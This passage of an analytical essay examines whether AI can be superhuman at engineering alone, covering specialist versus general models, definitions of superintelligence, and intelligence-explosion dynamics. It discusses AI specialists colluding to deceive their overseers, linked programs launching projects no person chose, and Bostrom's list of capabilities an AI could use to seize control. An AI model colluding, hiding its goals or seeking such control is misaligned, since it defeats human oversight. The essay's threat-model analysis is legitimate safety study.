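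The argument's conclusion is ambiguous because "general intelligence" could mean an AGI or a general superintelligence. A system that handled clients, regulators, budgets and suppliers as well as the best engineers do would probably be at human level on most cognitive tasks, and so close to an AGI. It would not have to be a general superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. It could be vastly superhuman at thermal design and only as good as a capable human at negotiation. Outstanding chief designers have all the abilities in the argument, but few would also make outstanding surgeons or novelists.

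The argument doesn't apply to the narrow solver because the solver leaves out much of an engineer's job, including finding out what the client needs. So the system that is easiest to confine is also less clearly superhuman at engineering as a whole.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Developers might try to get the abilities of a whole-project engineer by linking many narrow specialists, none of which is close to an AGI. Human engineering organisations work this way, and Drexler cites them as a precedent. But he warns that safe components can form a dangerous system, and that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves.

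Suppose the owners of the hypersonic design system add a program that buys parts for tests, another that assigns work to workshop staff, and a third that files applications with regulators. Each program has one limited job, but together with the design system they can spend money, direct people and correspond with governments, which is most of what an engineering company does. If the design system requests a part and the other programs approve all of each other's requests, the whole system could start a large project that no person had decided on.

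Testing each specialist separately would not reveal this. A system of 20 specialists requires 20 such tests, but it contains 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups. In most of those groups, the specialists would never interact in any important way, but the testers would have to know in which ones they do.

Drexler is more optimistic about the danger that the specialists might work together to deceive people. He argues that this collusion is fragile if the specialists are numerous, have different training and aims, and don't remember earlier rounds, and if any one of them can expose the deception. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan and each has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If they are ten copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the probability is 70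 percent.

These conditions suit a system that answers separate questions better than one that runs a long project. The specialist systems on an aircraft project have to share records for years, and a developer can save money by building all of these systems from the same model. The danger can also arise without collusion, for example if a scheduling program requires faster delivery and a purchasing program switches to a supplier that skips inspections, while both work as designed.

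### Specialised and general models in 2026

Drexler wanted specialists partly because they would be safer, but much of the recent case for them is that they would perform better. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task. They cite AlphaFold, whose developers greatly improved the prediction of protein structures by building a system for that task alone. They add that training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for space in the network or pull its settings in different directions.

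Goldfeder and colleagues' more theoretical argument uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is weak evidence about engineering because it covers all possible problems, including those with no useful pattern, while real branches of engineering share a great deal of mathematics and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

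The amount of training needed also depends on how much knowledge the fields share. Suppose a specialist in one field needs 1,000 units of training, 800 of them for the language, mathematics, physics and programming that every field uses. Training ten specialists from scratch would take 10,000 units. One general model could learn the shared material once and then the rest of each field, for a total of 800 + 10 × 200 = 2,800 units. Developers could also make ten specialists for 2,800 units by starting each from the same trained base, but every specialist would then contain the general knowledge that Drexler's 2015 plan tried to leave out.

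Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can quickly learn to exceed people at any important human task, and they measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system might move from specialising in aircraft one month to contract law the next. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has objected to their view that human intelligence is specialised, saying that brains could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that with realistic limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both views allow for a human engineer retraining as a lawyer, and confining a system to engineering would mean preventing that kind of generality.

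*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence for specialist models. It argues for "domain-specific superintelligence", meaning superhuman depth in a limited field, though not necessarily by a large margin. The method begins with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "this drug blocks that protein" and "that protein drives this disease". Software joins the facts into chains and turns these into exercises with worked reasoning. A small medical model trained on about 24,000 of these exercises outperformed larger general models on a set of 3,675 medical questions.

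Another small model was trained on chains of one to three links, with rewards for reasoning along the correct path. It could then handle questions that needed four or five links, and it beat the far larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest ones. This is good evidence that specialised training can make up for smaller size. But those general models are now about a year old, and the questions had the same chain-like structure as the small model's training exercises. Engineering also differs from answering medical questions because an engineer has to produce a design that nobody has made yet, rather than find an existing answer.

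Part of the case for small specialists is that they use less energy. Belova and colleagues propose choosing the model with the highest ratio of performance to cost:

performance in the field / (energy used + λ × money spent)

Here λ sets the weight of money relative to energy. A general model that scores 95 at a total cost of 100 has a ratio of 0.95, while a specialist that scores 90 at a cost of 5 has a ratio of 18. But a model that scores only 30 at a cost of 1 ranks above both, with a ratio of 30. The rule therefore needs a minimum performance score, as their emphasis on "sufficiency" suggests. For a bridge, even a small design improvement could be worth far more than the electricity used to find it.

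Engineering designs interact with safety regulation and manufacturing costs. In the same paper, Belova and colleagues therefore propose a coordinating model that would divide each job among specialists, let them consult one another, and check the combined answer against physical laws, simulations and safety standards. They expect this "society" of models to approach the breadth of a general intelligence as developers add more specialists, even though each model would remain limited to its field.

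The results from programming favour general-purpose models. The public models that match or beat skilled people in METR's coding tests are general-purpose, and so is the Claude model that ran unattended in the winning ISUCON entry. Specialised training still helps a great deal, and it more than doubled an Nvidia model's score on olympiad problems. The same general-purpose models do badly at designing physical things. Belova and colleagues would expect this, because they think language models reason deeply only where people have already put a field's concepts into rigorous form, as in mathematics and programming. Another likely reason for the gap is that developers can score programs quickly during training.

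General models are also starting to design proteins, which specialised programs used to do, but GPT-6.2 and Claude both still relied on such programs for part of the work. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which some models direct more specialised ones, and suggests that being a generalist is becoming a specialised role.

His 2015 plan kept engineering skill and the understanding of people in separate programs, but in the protein projects one model read the instructions, planned the work and did or directed the design. The easiest way to build a whole-project engineer is now probably to give a general model good engineering tools, which does nothing to confine its abilities to engineering. A developer could still choose to build a narrow solver like Google's chip-placement network or LEAP 71's rocket program, neither of which has or needs any knowledge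 of law or persuasion.

Software is probably the hardest branch of engineering to confine, because programs are useful in almost every field. Unlike a superhuman bridge designer, a superhuman programmer could in principle use its engineering skill to work in other fields, by writing software that trades shares, designs drugs or trains a specialist AI system for a subject it doesn't know.

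## Whether narrow superhuman performance counts as superintelligence

Many researchers would not call a system a superintelligence if it outclassed every engineer but was ordinary at everything else. Bostrom allows the word if the speaker names the field. Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, but some of it is about what intelligence is and whether anyone can measure it on a single scale.

### The argument for breadth

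The case against the narrow use rests on three premises:

1. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level.
2. Intelligence is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem.
3. A system that excels in only one domain lacks this ability.

If all three are true, a system that is superb only at engineering isn't a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues hold roughly this view. They require superhuman ability in virtually all domains of human interest and explicitly rule out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI and superintelligence, likewise lists AlphaFold, chess programs, and voice assistants such as Siri as narrow AI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo as superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

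Genewein and colleagues think that a system matching human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, even if it never surpassed them. This is reasonable, since nobody is a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and bridge designer at once. But it means that breadth can partly make up for a lack of depth, whereas a narrow system doesn't qualify however far it surpasses human experts.

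Two of their co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had worked out a mathematical version of the second premise much earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, task or world that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In principle, a tester would put the agent in every environment that a computer can simulate, record its expected total reward in each on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results:

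score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

Here K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A weighting like this is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

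Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that performs perfectly in the most complex one and gets no reward in the others scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that gets half the possible reward in the two simpler environments and none in the third scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8, or about 0.19, which is almost 200 times as high.

For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its past actions and usually repeats whichever brought the most reward. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

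However, nobody can calculate the measure exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with programs of up to 100 bits, although nearly all environments are more complex. A realistic simulation of a river, a bridge and its traffic would need far more than 100 bits. A brilliant bridge designer and a hopeless one could therefore have almost the same score if they did equally well in the simple environments. The measure gives very little credit for engineering ability, whether broad or narrow.

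Hutter himself later found another weakness, which is that the length of the shortest program depends on which reference computer runs it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a perverse choice of computer can give almost any behaviour a nearly perfect score. On such a computer, a very short program describes a world that stops all rewards forever if the agent departs from some chosen behaviour. That world gets so much weight that the chosen behaviour scores near the maximum, even if it is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but they know of no accepted way to pick a natural one and conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones.

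Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current or future human interest. Engineering would then matter a lot, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest people and how much each counts. So the measure makes the second premise precise but does not show that it is true.

### Savants

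In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, John Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, uses the word "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator and a program that predicts protein structures both qualify. He mentions the term "narrow superintelligence", but objects that it is wordier and "corrupts" the definition of superintelligence that he attributes to Bostrom and Good.

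The objection is fair to Good, whose definition covers all intellectual activities. It is less fair to Bostrom, who introduced the engineering kind himself.

Sotos's two categories, savant and superintelligence, also don't cover every system. In his illustrative chart of 20 domains, the savant exceeds people in two and the superintelligence in 17, so a system that exceeded people in eight would fit neither category. A system superhuman across all of engineering would be a savant if the chart counted engineering as one domain, but would fit neither category if the chart listed civil, chemical, electrical and several other branches separately.

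The word "savant" has problems of its own. The philosopher Susan Schneider applies it to chatbots because they combine superhuman skills with surprising weaknesses, though their range is much wider than a calculator's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain that many autistic people object to the label because it feeds a stereotype about them. The label also implies striking deficits, which a superhuman chip designer wouldn't have if it were about as good as an average person at everything else.

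### The argument for naming the domain

The simplest defence of the term "engineering superintelligence" is that "engineering" specifies what the system is good at. People already understand "chess genius" this way and don't expect a chess genius to be good with money. Belova and colleagues similarly define domain-specific superintelligence as "super-human, but qualified by its adjective". They recognise that the AI industry generally uses "superintelligence" on its own to mean something beyond AGI.

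This defence works only if people keep the qualifier. A company might announce a "superintelligence for circuit design", an investor might shorten it to "superintelligence", and a newspaper reader might imagine a machine that could run a government. Sotos's term "savant" would cause less confusion, because few people would take it to mean a machine that is good at everything.

Another argument for counting narrow performance is that human genius is specialised too. People admire great mathematicians for their mathematics, even those who are unremarkable at other things. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, suggest that depth might characterise superintelligence, meaning the ability to outperform the best human experts in a specialised domain. Their examples include proving open conjectures in number theory and discovering drugs for rare cancers.

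But great mathematicians also have a wide range of ordinary abilities, such as holding conversations, finding their way around unfamiliar cities and noticing when a question makes no sense. AlphaFold has nothing comparable. The comparison with mathematicians works much better for a general-purpose model that is vastly superhuman at engineering and merely competent elsewhere.

A third argument is that the consequences of a superhuman system may depend more on its domain than on its breadth. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, writes that an AI could be dangerous if it surpassed people in only "a few strategic domains". Chess is evidently not one of them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) expresses great confidence that the game-playing program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters together won one. Nobody has held this match, but AlphaZero's lead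 is clearly enormous, and it has had little effect on anything except board games. An equal lead in engineering would affect what people build.

Sotos agrees about the consequences, though he dislikes the terminology. He argues that how much harm a system can do depends on what it can act through, such as laboratories, weapons or words, and he considers people using savant software a nearer danger than a superintelligence. This is a good reason to pay attention to narrow systems, but it doesn't show that they should be called superintelligence, since a dam can also have huge consequences and isn't called intelligent.

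### Who uses the narrow sense

Some AI researchers already call narrow systems superintelligent. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) call AlphaGo and AlphaZero compelling examples of superintelligent AI, the opposite of Genewein and colleagues' verdict on AlphaGo. They want to train programming agents in a similar way, by having a model compete against itself. One copy of the model damages real software and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, and another copy tries to repair it. The first copy gets the highest reward for bugs that are hard but possible to fix. A bug that the second copy fixes in one attempt out of ten scores 0.82, one that it fixes half the time scores 0.1, and one that it always or never fixes scores −0.8.

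This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the test made from real bugs, and by 7.8 points on a harder test. It also worked better than training the same model on bug reports and tests that people had written or checked. These results compare versions of an AI model, so they don't show that it surpasses engineers. Wei and colleagues call their method a first step, so "superintelligent" describes their goal.

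Gholinejad uses the term "superintelligent software engineering" partly because Wei and colleagues had named superintelligent agents as their target. The threshold is much lower than Bostrom's. An agent has to produce work that a project's own engineers could not produce, or could not check line by line, in the time available. If a team can review 40 changes a day and an agent makes 400, the team cannot check most of the agent's work, even if each change is ordinary. Gholinejad treats a fast but ordinary agent as a transitional case, to which the same rules of supervision apply. The threshold also depends on who works on the project, so an agent could meet it at a start-up with two junior programmers but not at a large company with hundreds of experts. This makes sense for deciding how to supervise an agent, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how the agent compares with the best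 engineers in the world.

Companies have adopted the narrow sense too. Microsoft has written about a path to "medical superintelligence", and the start-up Harmonic describes its goal as "mathematical superintelligence". Both have a commercial reason to use the word, since it is likely to attract more investors and customers than "a good diagnostic program". Several of Wei's co-authors work for Meta, which develops the model they trained, as their paper discloses. Commercial interest is a good reason to ask which tasks the system performed and which people it beat, though it doesn't make the word wrong.

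### Winning without understanding

Chess seems to offer the clearest example of superintelligence in one domain, but even that is disputed. A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, argues that the leading chess program doesn't qualify. Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, while the human record is 2,882. By the Elo formula, a lead of 818 points gives an expected score of about 0.99 per game, so the best human in history could hope for roughly two draws in 110 games. (This is only a rough estimate, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.)

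Yet the post includes a position that Stockfish gets badly wrong. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but they can't break through, and Black can hold out by moving the king back and forth. Chess players call this a fortress. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on a neural network, reportedly does no better. The post also describes a puzzle in which its author and a friend found a fortress that the program had missed, though it took them hours.

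Commenters thought this proved less than the title suggested. One explained that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers have not focused on them. Every proposed change to the program has to pass a long series of games against the existing version, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker version that could detect them. The post's author accepted that this flaw was probably fixable but saw it as a sign of a deeper one, that the program evaluates a position piece by piece while people can grasp it as a whole. Another commenter objected that the argument didn't justify its "juicy title", and "Dominant doesn't mean perfect" was proposed in the discussion as an alternative.

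The disagreement comes from using two different standards. Bostrom describes engineering superintelligence in terms of outperforming people, and by that standard Stockfish is an excellent candidate for a chess superintelligence. The post instead requires understanding chess better than every human in every situation. That seems too strict, because a strong amateur sometimes spots a move a world champion missed, and nobody concludes that the amateur understands chess better.

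Stockfish's developers keep the changes that win more games, so a rare blind spot like the fortress can survive for years if fixing it doesn't improve results. Developers who judged a bridge-designing system by its average score might leave similar blind spots in place. The consequences could be much worse than in chess, where misjudging a fortress usually loses the program half a point, because a misjudged foundation could bring down a bridge. A system with such a flaw might still be vastly better than human engineers overall, but its clients would need to know about the flaw.

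### Doubts about a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked from lower to higher. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they argue that combining performance across all goals and environments into one number requires arbitrary choices. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible model with different weights gives a very different result.

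Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in people. An image-recognition program may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. This looks idiotic to people, just as falling for optical illusions might look idiotic to a machine. They conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't prove a lack of intelligence and that an excellent IQ score doesn't prove broad ability. They would give up the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, since every intelligence is narrow in some ways. Humans, for example, can't detect electric fields in water.

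This criticism is most damaging to claims about overall intelligence. Saying that a system is vastly better than people at placing blocks on a chip doesn't require a universal scale of intelligence. But claims about "engineering" have a smaller version of the same problem, because engineering combines many skills and the verdict can depend on how much weight each one gets.

The weights don't matter if a system beats people at every skill on the list, because it then comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. This favours requiring breadth, since a system that surpasses people at nearly everything is superior on almost any reasonable scale, while the ranking of a narrow system depends on the scale. The same reasoning applies within engineering to a system that beats the best specialists at every stage of every branch. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever surpass people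 in virtually all intellectual tasks, and expect systems with uneven abilities instead.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is now easy to write a program that plays far better. They think people feel general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Yampolskiy makes a similar point by imagining a company that announces a human-level AI and explains that it can't multiply 317 by 913 because most people can't either.

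If people are specialised, specialisation alone can't disqualify a machine from being intelligent. But people can handle far more kinds of problem than AlphaFold can, and that difference is enough to justify using different words for the two.

Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, speed of learning, can reverse a ranking based on current performance. Suppose one system designs superb turbines but needs six months of retraining before it can design a pump, while another is currently mediocre at both but can master any new machine in a day. The fast learner ranks higher on speed of learning, even though the turbine designer ranks higher under Bostrom's definition.

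### Five systems

The table applies these views to five systems. Some of the verdicts are inferences, because none of these authors discusses all five.

| System | Genewein and colleagues: superintelligence? | Sotos: savant? | Bostrom's naming rule | Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Goldfeder and colleagues: superhuman adaptability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | no | yes | superhuman at arithmetic | extremely narrow | no, it learns nothing |
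| Stockfish | no | yes | chess superintelligence, on a generous reading | superhuman, with odd blind spots | no, it only plays chess |
| AlphaFold | no | yes | at most a superintelligence for predicting protein structures | superhuman in a small range | no, though it shows the value of specialising |
| Superhuman chip designer | no | yes | chip-design superintelligence, if the lead is vast | depends on its strengths and gaps | only if it can learn other human tasks |
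| System superhuman across all engineering | no | depends on how one counts domains | engineering superintelligence, if the lead is vast | broad, but probably still uneven | only if it can learn other human tasks |

Superintelligence in a named domain must require more than a vast lead over people, because otherwise a pocket calculator would be an arithmetic superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that computers have long outperformed people in very narrow domains such as floating-point arithmetic. Their lead there is far greater than AlphaFold's over the most capable scientists. Bostrom says only that calculators outperform people at arithmetic, whereas he calls his example of an engineering superintelligence an "intellect".

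### When breadth within a domain matters

A definition could sensibly also require that the domain be varied enough to demand intelligence. A calculator follows the same procedures whatever numbers it receives. Stockfish analyses new positions, but the rules and the aim never change. AlphaFold receives new proteins, but the kind of question is always the same. A chip designer has to deal with new purposes, new factory processes and trade-offs between speed and power use. An engineer may first have to work out whether to build a machine, a bridge or nothing.

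Legg and Hutter's remark about changing the rules of chess suggests a practical test, which is to change the rules within the system's own domain. A system that designs chips might be given a manufacturing process with unfamiliar restrictions, and one that designs bridges might have to design for the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth. A system that adapts has some of the flexibility that the argument for breadth requires, even if it works only in engineering, while one that fails until its developers rebuild it is closer to a specialised tool.

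This undermines the third premise for large domains. Engineering includes so many different problems that a system superhuman across all of it would have to be intelligent in roughly the ordinary sense. A superhuman chip designer would probably qualify too if it handled the whole design, but a program that only placed circuit blocks on the chip would not. Yampolskiy allows for such cases by distinguishing unlimited generality from generality within certain domains.

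The result of the test can depend on what the tester counts as the system. AlphaZero's learning program mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules of each, so Erler and Müller call Deep Blue narrower than AlphaZero. If the rules of chess changed, that learning program could train again and probably play well within a day or so, but the network already trained for ordinary chess might play badly. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison under Legg and Hutter's measure should use the learning method and not just the trained model. Someone choosing an engineering system would care about both the learning method and the trained model, since a client with an urgent repair can't wait for retraining.

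Breadth within a domain also matters when a system's label covers more than its test did. Dedhia and colleagues, who built the small medical model that outperformed larger general ones, describe it as a step towards medical superintelligence. Their questions covered 15 categories of disease, because a superintelligent medical specialist would have to reason well in each of them. But the questions were all multiple choice, so they tested very little of a doctor's work, which includes examining patients, choosing tests and explaining risks. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could answer medical questions. An engineering equivalent would be a test that covered structural calculations for bridges, aircraft and chemical plants but included no design work.

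### Disagreements that would survive a change of words

Genewein and colleagues would have little left to argue about with Bostrom if both sides knew exactly what a system can do, which suggests that their dispute is largely verbal. Genewein and colleagues use ASI to mean "artificial general superintelligence", so they can deny that AlphaFold is ASI and still call some other system an engineering superintelligence. Sotos could call that same system an engineering savant and expect exactly the same designs from it.

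Other disagreements would remain. Goldfeder and colleagues would want to measure how fast the system learns, while someone who followed Bostrom would compare its current designs with those of the best engineers. Legg and Hutter would look for a general measure of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would consider any such measure arbitrary. The commenters on the Stockfish post could settle part of their argument by building a version of Stockfish that recognises fortresses and checking whether it still misjudges other positions that people find easy.

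The choice of definition can have practical effects even if it is purely verbal. Suppose a law required a licence for any "superintelligence" and defined it as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A company would not need a licence to run a system that was better at design than every engineer in the world, because design is only one domain. If the law instead covered any system vastly better than people in at least one domain, shops would need a licence to sell calculators. Legislators could avoid both results by listing the abilities that concern them, such as designing weapons or writing software that breaks into other computers, and setting a threshold for each.

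## What superhuman engineering alone could change

A system that surpassed every engineer could change almost everything people build, from pumps to power stations. The effects would be much larger if it could also improve AI systems, because the improved systems might then make further improvements.

### Good's argument

Good set out this possibility in 1965. His argument has four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
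2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
3. It could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines that are better at design.
4. Those machines could design even better ones, so the improvement feeds on itself.

I. J. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow from building an ultraintelligent machine. The argument works fairly well for one generation of machines. If people can build a machine that is far better at design than they are, that machine should be able to build something better than itself, unless it is already close to a limit.

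Self-improvement can continue forever without becoming an explosion. Suppose the original machine scores 100 on some scale of design skill, its successor scores 110, and the next two score 115 and 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine designs a better one, as Good predicted, but none reaches 120.

Good's argument relies only on the machine's skill at design. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a similar point about Bostrom's later version, in which an intelligence explosion requires superhuman ability only in the domains relevant to improving intelligence. An engineering superintelligence could therefore be enough to start one, if its skills include engineering AI. A system that was superb at designing bridges and engines but couldn't write software would not start one.

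Building AI also involves work that may not count as engineering, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats engineering, which includes writing code and setting up infrastructure, as one of two broad categories of work on a leading model. If a system were brilliant at engineering but had only average research judgement, people would still have to choose the experiments, and their choices would limit how fast the AI improved.

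### Technology without strategy or persuasion

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Technology research could provide weapons, surveillance and space transport. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so a system could vastly outperform the best engineers and still fall short.

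Technology research achieves little on its own. Suppose a system designs a plant that makes fresh water from seawater at a tenth of today's cost. Somebody still has to pay for the plant, find a site, get permission from the coastal authority and win over nearby residents. A system without strategic skill might fail to rank the water plant above a quieter lawnmower when choosing what to design. If it had goals of its own, it would also struggle to hide them or to recruit helpers.

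A government or large company already has planners, lawyers, negotiators and money, so it could make far more use of an engineering superintelligence than someone who lacks them. The danger of the system therefore depends heavily on who operates it. A system that also had superhuman strategy and persuasion could, in principle, do without an operator with these resources.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no similar gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

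A commenter on the summary argued that people have become enormously more capable over the last 20,000 years because they accumulated knowledge and technology, rather than because they became more intelligent. This is a good objection to treating raw intelligence as power, but it is weaker against engineering. If the commenter is right, much of human power comes from the things engineers produce, and an engineering superintelligence would add to those directly, as long as somebody built its designs.

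### Designing ahead of what anyone can build

Drexler considered this delay between design and construction in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described automated engineering, in which a computer system turns broad specifications into detailed designs with little or no human help. He also described "design ahead", the use of known science to design things that nobody can build until better tools arrive. The tools he had in mind were assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely.

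Designing ahead can save a lot of time. Suppose a new way of printing metal takes five years to develop, and engineers then need four years to design an engine that takes advantage of it. The first good engine arrives after nine years. If an AI system designs the engine while others are still developing the printer, the engine could arrive soon after the fifth year, even though the AI did not speed up the printer's development.

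The saving could apply to thousands of products at once. A system with spare computing time could prepare designs for engines, heat exchangers and surgical tools for the same printer, and manufacturers could start making all of them in the month the printer became available. Several years of normal progress would then arrive in a short time. Regulators would have less time to learn from early products, because the first ones might already be advanced.

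However, this works only if the designers can predict what the new tool will do. If the printer unexpectedly leaves tiny holes in the metal, every design that relied on solid metal may need changes. The method therefore suits improved versions of familiar tools better than tools that rely on poorly understood science. An engineering superintelligence could prepare for several outcomes by designing one engine for solid metal and another for metal with holes, but it could not prepare for every surprise.

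### Three ways for AI to speed up AI

The same delay affects how quickly AI could improve itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI.

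Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth for roughly the same three sources of progress: algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, and spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Together, these multiply "effective compute", which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware, by about 11 each year. People and existing tools produced most of this growth, so these rates are the baseline an engineering superintelligence would have to improve on. The times in the table are rough.

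| Loop | Recent yearly growth | Time for one turn | What an engineering superintelligence could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 3 times | weeks to months, mostly for experiments and training | nearly all of it, if it also chooses good experiments |
| Chip technology | 1.5 times | one to three years, including months in the factory | the chip design and much of the factory process, but not the physical tests |
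| Chip production | 2.5 times, counted as spending | several years for a new factory | factory and robot designs, which others would have to build |

Google has already completed the software loop on a small scale, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and slightly sped up their training. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit, which was a similar step in chip technology.

Software offers the largest quick gain. If AI doubled the pace of progress in algorithms, they would improve 9-fold (3 × 3) in a year instead of 3-fold, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Doubling the pace of chip technology would raise that growth to only about 17-fold, and the gain would come later because factories would first have to make the new chips.

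Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, examine how software improvements could speed up further improvements once AI fully automates AI research. In their analysis, progress can accelerate without more hardware, but not indefinitely. Algorithms can extract only so much performance from the same chips, just as an error-correcting code cannot beat Shannon's limit.

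The time each turn takes also determines what kind of growth is possible. If every turn doubles a system's ability and takes three months, its ability grows 16-fold in a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each turn still doubles ability but takes half as long as the one before, the turns last 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. Infinitely many turns would then fit into six months, and ability would become infinite at the end of that period, which is a mathematical singularity.

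The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such a singularity can occur only if the time per turn rapidly approaches zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without one. If every software turn took at least a week, there would be no singularity, but 52 doublings a year would still be extraordinary. If each doubling needed a new factory that took three years to build, ten doublings would take 30 years.

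### Whether the improvement runs down

Growth also depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Benthall starts from Bostrom's simple formula:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

If a system puts part of its growing intelligence into improving itself, and the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty instead rises in proportion to its intelligence, growth is linear, because a system twice as capable does twice as much research on problems that are twice as hard, and so advances no faster than before.

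Benthall also argues that a program can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself. It eventually needs faster hardware or better data, which depend on the outside world. This limit is less severe for an engineering superintelligence, which could design the hardware and the instruments that collect the data, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build them. In the protein and jet-engine trials, making and testing the designs took much of the time.

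There is good evidence that research gets harder as a field advances. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies devoted far more people and money to the work. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

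Thorstad also warns against extending a period of rapid growth into the future. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population predicted an infinite population by 2026. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such claims need very strong evidence and that Bostrom's arguments don't provide it.

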